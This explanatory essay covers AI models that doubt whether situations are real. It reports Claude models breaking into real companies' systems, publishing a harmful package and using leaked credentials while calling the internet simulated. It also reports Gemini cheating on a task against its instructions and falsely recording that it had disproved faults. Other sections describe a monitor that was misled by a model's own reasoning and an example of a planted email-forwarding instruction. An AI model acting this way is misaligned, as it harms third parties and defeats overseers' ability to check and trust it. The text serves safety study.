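Prompts that give no clue to the date could show whether the model suspects tests in general or is only confused about the year, because only a general suspicion should lead it to doubt them. The users' examples can't settle this because they involve recent dates or events. The older Gemini 2.5 made the same mistake about the year, which fits the second explanation. Both explanations could also be true, if an impossible-looking date makes the model suspect a test.

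In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes sending the model a picture from a security camera and being told that the year was wrong. The user played along and eventually convinced it that they were writing from the future, a far less plausible explanation than the ordinary one it had rejected. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user reports that a Gemini coding agent offered to add references to a website and made up the links, while the regular Gemini app found real ones.

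Such doubts can spread between models. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents work together for weeks with little human help. Gemini 3 Pro believed it was in a "simulated 2025", and both Gemini models blamed their own misplaced clicks on faults in the platform. When a staff member said the mistakes were the models' own, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the faults. Nobody could, and Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the faults itself.

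Other agents, including Anthropic's usually trusting Claude models, came to believe the faults were real and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. Each agent that repeated the story seemed to confirm it, though they had all heard it from the same source. Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts who say their account is not rigorous, and they think the reasoning they could see may have been a summary written by another model.

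### What a model thinks the staging is for

Google DeepMind researchers found that how well Gemini behaves when it suspects a test depends on what kind of test it suspects. They put Gemini in invented situations, such as one in which a clinic could pass an audit only by falsifying patient records, and used another model to classify its reasoning. Gemini acted unethically less often than its average when it took the situation for a trap or a safety test, and more often than average when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

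In one task, Gemini had to find a number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 guesses, and the hints "higher" and "lower" were wrong 30% of the time. Each hint carries at most about 0.12 bits of information and the number takes 10 bits to specify, so an honest player will usually fail. Gemini often looked up the answer in a file, even when the instructions prohibited cheating and allowed it to give up.

The researchers had no direct evidence that the belief caused the behaviour. A situation that looks like a puzzle may also encourage cheating for other reasons. But their results show that reasoning about what lies outside the scenario, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", doesn't reliably make a model more careful.

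### When the exercise was real

Gemini mostly wasted time on its doubts, but some of Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems while describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers security exercises in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

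In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one security firm's leaked credentials to get into the firm's database. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise some genuine security certificates and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Gemini had made the same mistake about the date.

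In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to assume that whatever they found was part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September 2026 after a longer investigation, which also covered a fourth incident. It acknowledged that in July it had inferred the models' beliefs from their stated beliefs. It now found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

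### Testing what the models believed

The investigators first showed the program outputs from each model's incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of that model and asked whether each output came from a real or a simulated system. They compared the answers with what the model had written during the incident.

| Model | Judged real when shown singly | Described as real during the incident |
|---|---|---|
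| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

During the incident, Mythos 5 attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and didn't discuss the question for another 27%. The internal model's 31% is much higher partly because its figures cover only a period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

Part of each gap could have an innocent explanation. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on a task. The original had also read that it was offline, and a strong prior should affect how a reader interprets a doubtful output.

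Strong enough evidence can outweigh that prior, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model begins 99.9% sure that everything it can reach is simulated, and that one exercise in 10,000 includes a convincing copy of the whole internet. If the model then finds what looks like the whole internet, the odds are about ten to one that it is real. The internal model decided that it was inside a sealed replica with a false date. This explained everything it saw, but such a replica was very improbable to begin with, as in Huemer's reply about the brain in a vat.

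The internal model had some evidence for its mistaken view that the internet was simulated. A well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. When the investigators replayed this period many times, the model reached the same conclusion in 75% of the replays.

In other replays they edited the evidence first, a method they call resampling. They chose a point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Its actions didn't clearly change, and it went outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the added signs.

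The model's behavior changed when one line of the output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. It never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

A reminder to stay within the exercise also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since reading it.

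### Sincere error or rationalisation

Mythos 5 could plausibly have made a sincere mistake. Its instructions were false, and much of its training was in simulations, where "this is simulated" was the right answer. Similarly, Gemini had only read about 2025 as the future. Both models may have learned a rule that was true of their training data but false afterwards. Anthropic also found no sign that Mythos 5 tried to hide what it was doing, and a model that knew the truth and didn't care would have ignored the unambiguous line.

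Other results are hard to reconcile with an honest attempt to find the truth. The investigators asked Mythos 5 at several points in the transcript whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, hundreds of steps later, it did so in almost none, although the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

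Its answers also depended on things irrelevant to the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it went back in 56% of cases to being certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% when challenged. Being asked for a reason is not evidence about whether the target was real, so the estimate shouldn't have changed.

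The investigators also examined the model's activations, partly with a tool that turns them into written descriptions. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's output indicated that it was real. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

The contrast between words and actions is also less clear than it looks. A model that says its target "might" be real hasn't necessarily changed its mind. When the investigators asked directly about effects on real systems, the model acknowledged them only 17% of the time with the added signs, compared with 10% without them, and the margins of error overlapped. The signs may have led the model to hedge without making it much less confident that the target was staged.

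The most plausible reading lies between these two. Mythos 5 seems to have leaned towards the conclusion that suited its task and then almost ignored the chance that it was wrong. This was reckless even if the model was sincere. If abandoning an exercise does 1 unit of harm and breaking into a real company does 1,000, a 5% chance that the company is real makes the expected harm of breaking in 50. At 1% it is still 10, so the model's own estimates didn't justify what it did.

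In July, Anthropic was encouraged that the internal model had stopped after recognising a real company's name. But in September's replays from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought a fresh 5.5% chance, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the chances weren't independent, it might have gone on indefinitely. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted its bias, conceding at least part of it in every answer. In 28% of answers, it also concluded that the internet was real.

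All these replays begin partway through a transcript, so the model may only have been continuing what it had already started. Other AI models classified most of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate separately.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only when they said the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

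### The monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a Claude model, reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. When the investigators removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

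The monitor was supposed to be an independent check, but it took the most important fact from the model it was monitoring. But hiding the reasoning from every monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The same monitor caught the internal model's incident only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. An overseer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and treat a large difference between the results as a warning.

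A monitor that judges each action before it happens would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal model's. The investigators think the difference may be because the internal model's behaviour closely resembled an ordinary exercise, which the monitor was instructed to allow.

### Planted instructions

A model can also fail by trusting its inputs too much. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise a web page, and someone has written on the page that any AI reading it should forward the user's emails to them. The model receives both the page and the user's request as text, and it may obey the planted instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Such instructions can also arrive in an email, a document or the output of another program.

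Distrusting everything it retrieves is a poor defence for a model, because it would then have the same problem Gemini 3 started with. One user wondered whether training against planted instructions had helped cause that problem. It is better for a model to judge separately whether a text is true and whether its author has any right to give orders. For example, a news site is good evidence of the date, but it has no authority to tell a model what to do with someone's email.

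False information can also come from people a model is supposed to obey. The people running the exercise told the Claude models, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. Such an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to work, whereas a model that discovers a claim is false has to guess what else still holds.

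### Edits to a model's own words

Someone with enough access can also alter a model's own writing. The September investigators replayed the point at which the internal model had stopped its attack and inserted a sentence at the start of its next piece of reasoning. The model stopped in every replay when they wrote that the environment was real, and in none when they wrote that it was simulated. Even a neutral sentence raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%.

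*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice when their own output is altered. While a model was answering a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" it wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested each of 19 openly available models on 100 questions with 100 such words, plus the phrase "Mandela effect" as a hint. Three of the models also judged the replies by majority vote.

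Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Between 12% and 48% still gave the right answer. One model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself. Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on an odd word, but fewer than one in a thousand overall stated that two words had been swapped. The more common explanations were a typing error, a mistake in the question or a joke by the model itself.

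After a swap, every model became less sure of its next words, whose average probability fell by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.7. Cetoli concludes that the models register the interference internally but cannot report it. The measurement does not establish this, because any odd word makes the following text harder to predict, whoever wrote it. And for a model with no reason to expect tampering, a typing error is the more probable explanation for an odd word.

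The test left out the largest models and ran every model it included in its default settings, which may have kept some from reasoning before they answered. The results still give reason to doubt that a model will report that someone has altered its reasoning. According to Cetoli, two other studies that altered models' reasoning and then asked them about it also found only modest rates of detection.

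### Acting as if it is real

Developers can tell a model what to do when it can't settle whether a situation is real. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic counts "refusing to deceive yourself" as part of honesty and wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence. It doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks, but it also doesn't want Claude to refuse to engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios or fiction.

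A simple rule would be to act as if every situation is real. If p is the chance that it is real, H the harm the action would then do, and C the cost of holding back for nothing, a model should hold back when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With H at 1,000 and C at 1, this means holding back whenever p is above about 0.1%. At such low thresholds the model doesn't have to estimate p, which is useful if its estimates are biased towards whatever lets it continue. But the formula covers only harm from going ahead, and the rule does badly in some other cases.

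| Case | What "act as if it is real" recommends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 hears that it is 2025 | Use the date and check it when possible | Good |
| Mythos 5 reaches a public registry | Don't publish the package | Good |
| Claude Opus 4.7 finds a real company | Nothing new, since it already thinks the company is real | No help |
| A web page reports an emergency and orders a payment | Pay | Bad |
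| A novelist asks for a villain's threats | Refuse | Bad |
| A satellite reports five missiles | Retaliate | Disastrous |

In another of the July incidents, Opus 4.7 came across and attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When questioned later, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. In replays, extra evidence that the company was real made no difference; the model needed a rule about permission. A notice forbidding access lowered the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

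Permission also separates a legitimate exercise from an attack. A security tester may break into a real computer if its owner has agreed. In the novelist's case, no real person receives the threats, so treating them as real would only make the model less useful.

In the emergency and missile cases, the rule fails because following it means taking a drastic step that only a true report would justify. Whoever planted the emergency on the web page wants the model to take it at face value. A better rule is to choose an action that is acceptable whether the situation is real or staged, like the armed escort for the guard. The model could ask the user about the payment before making it, and Petrov's superiors could wait for radar.

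Stopping is often the acceptable action for a model in the middle of a task, but the model needs a way to stop. When the investigators gave the internal model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of finding its original target gone. Training can also make stopping easier. Anthropic had removed from Mythos 5's training some impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

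In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried seven more times to give up, and between those attempts it broke into a real organisation's computer.
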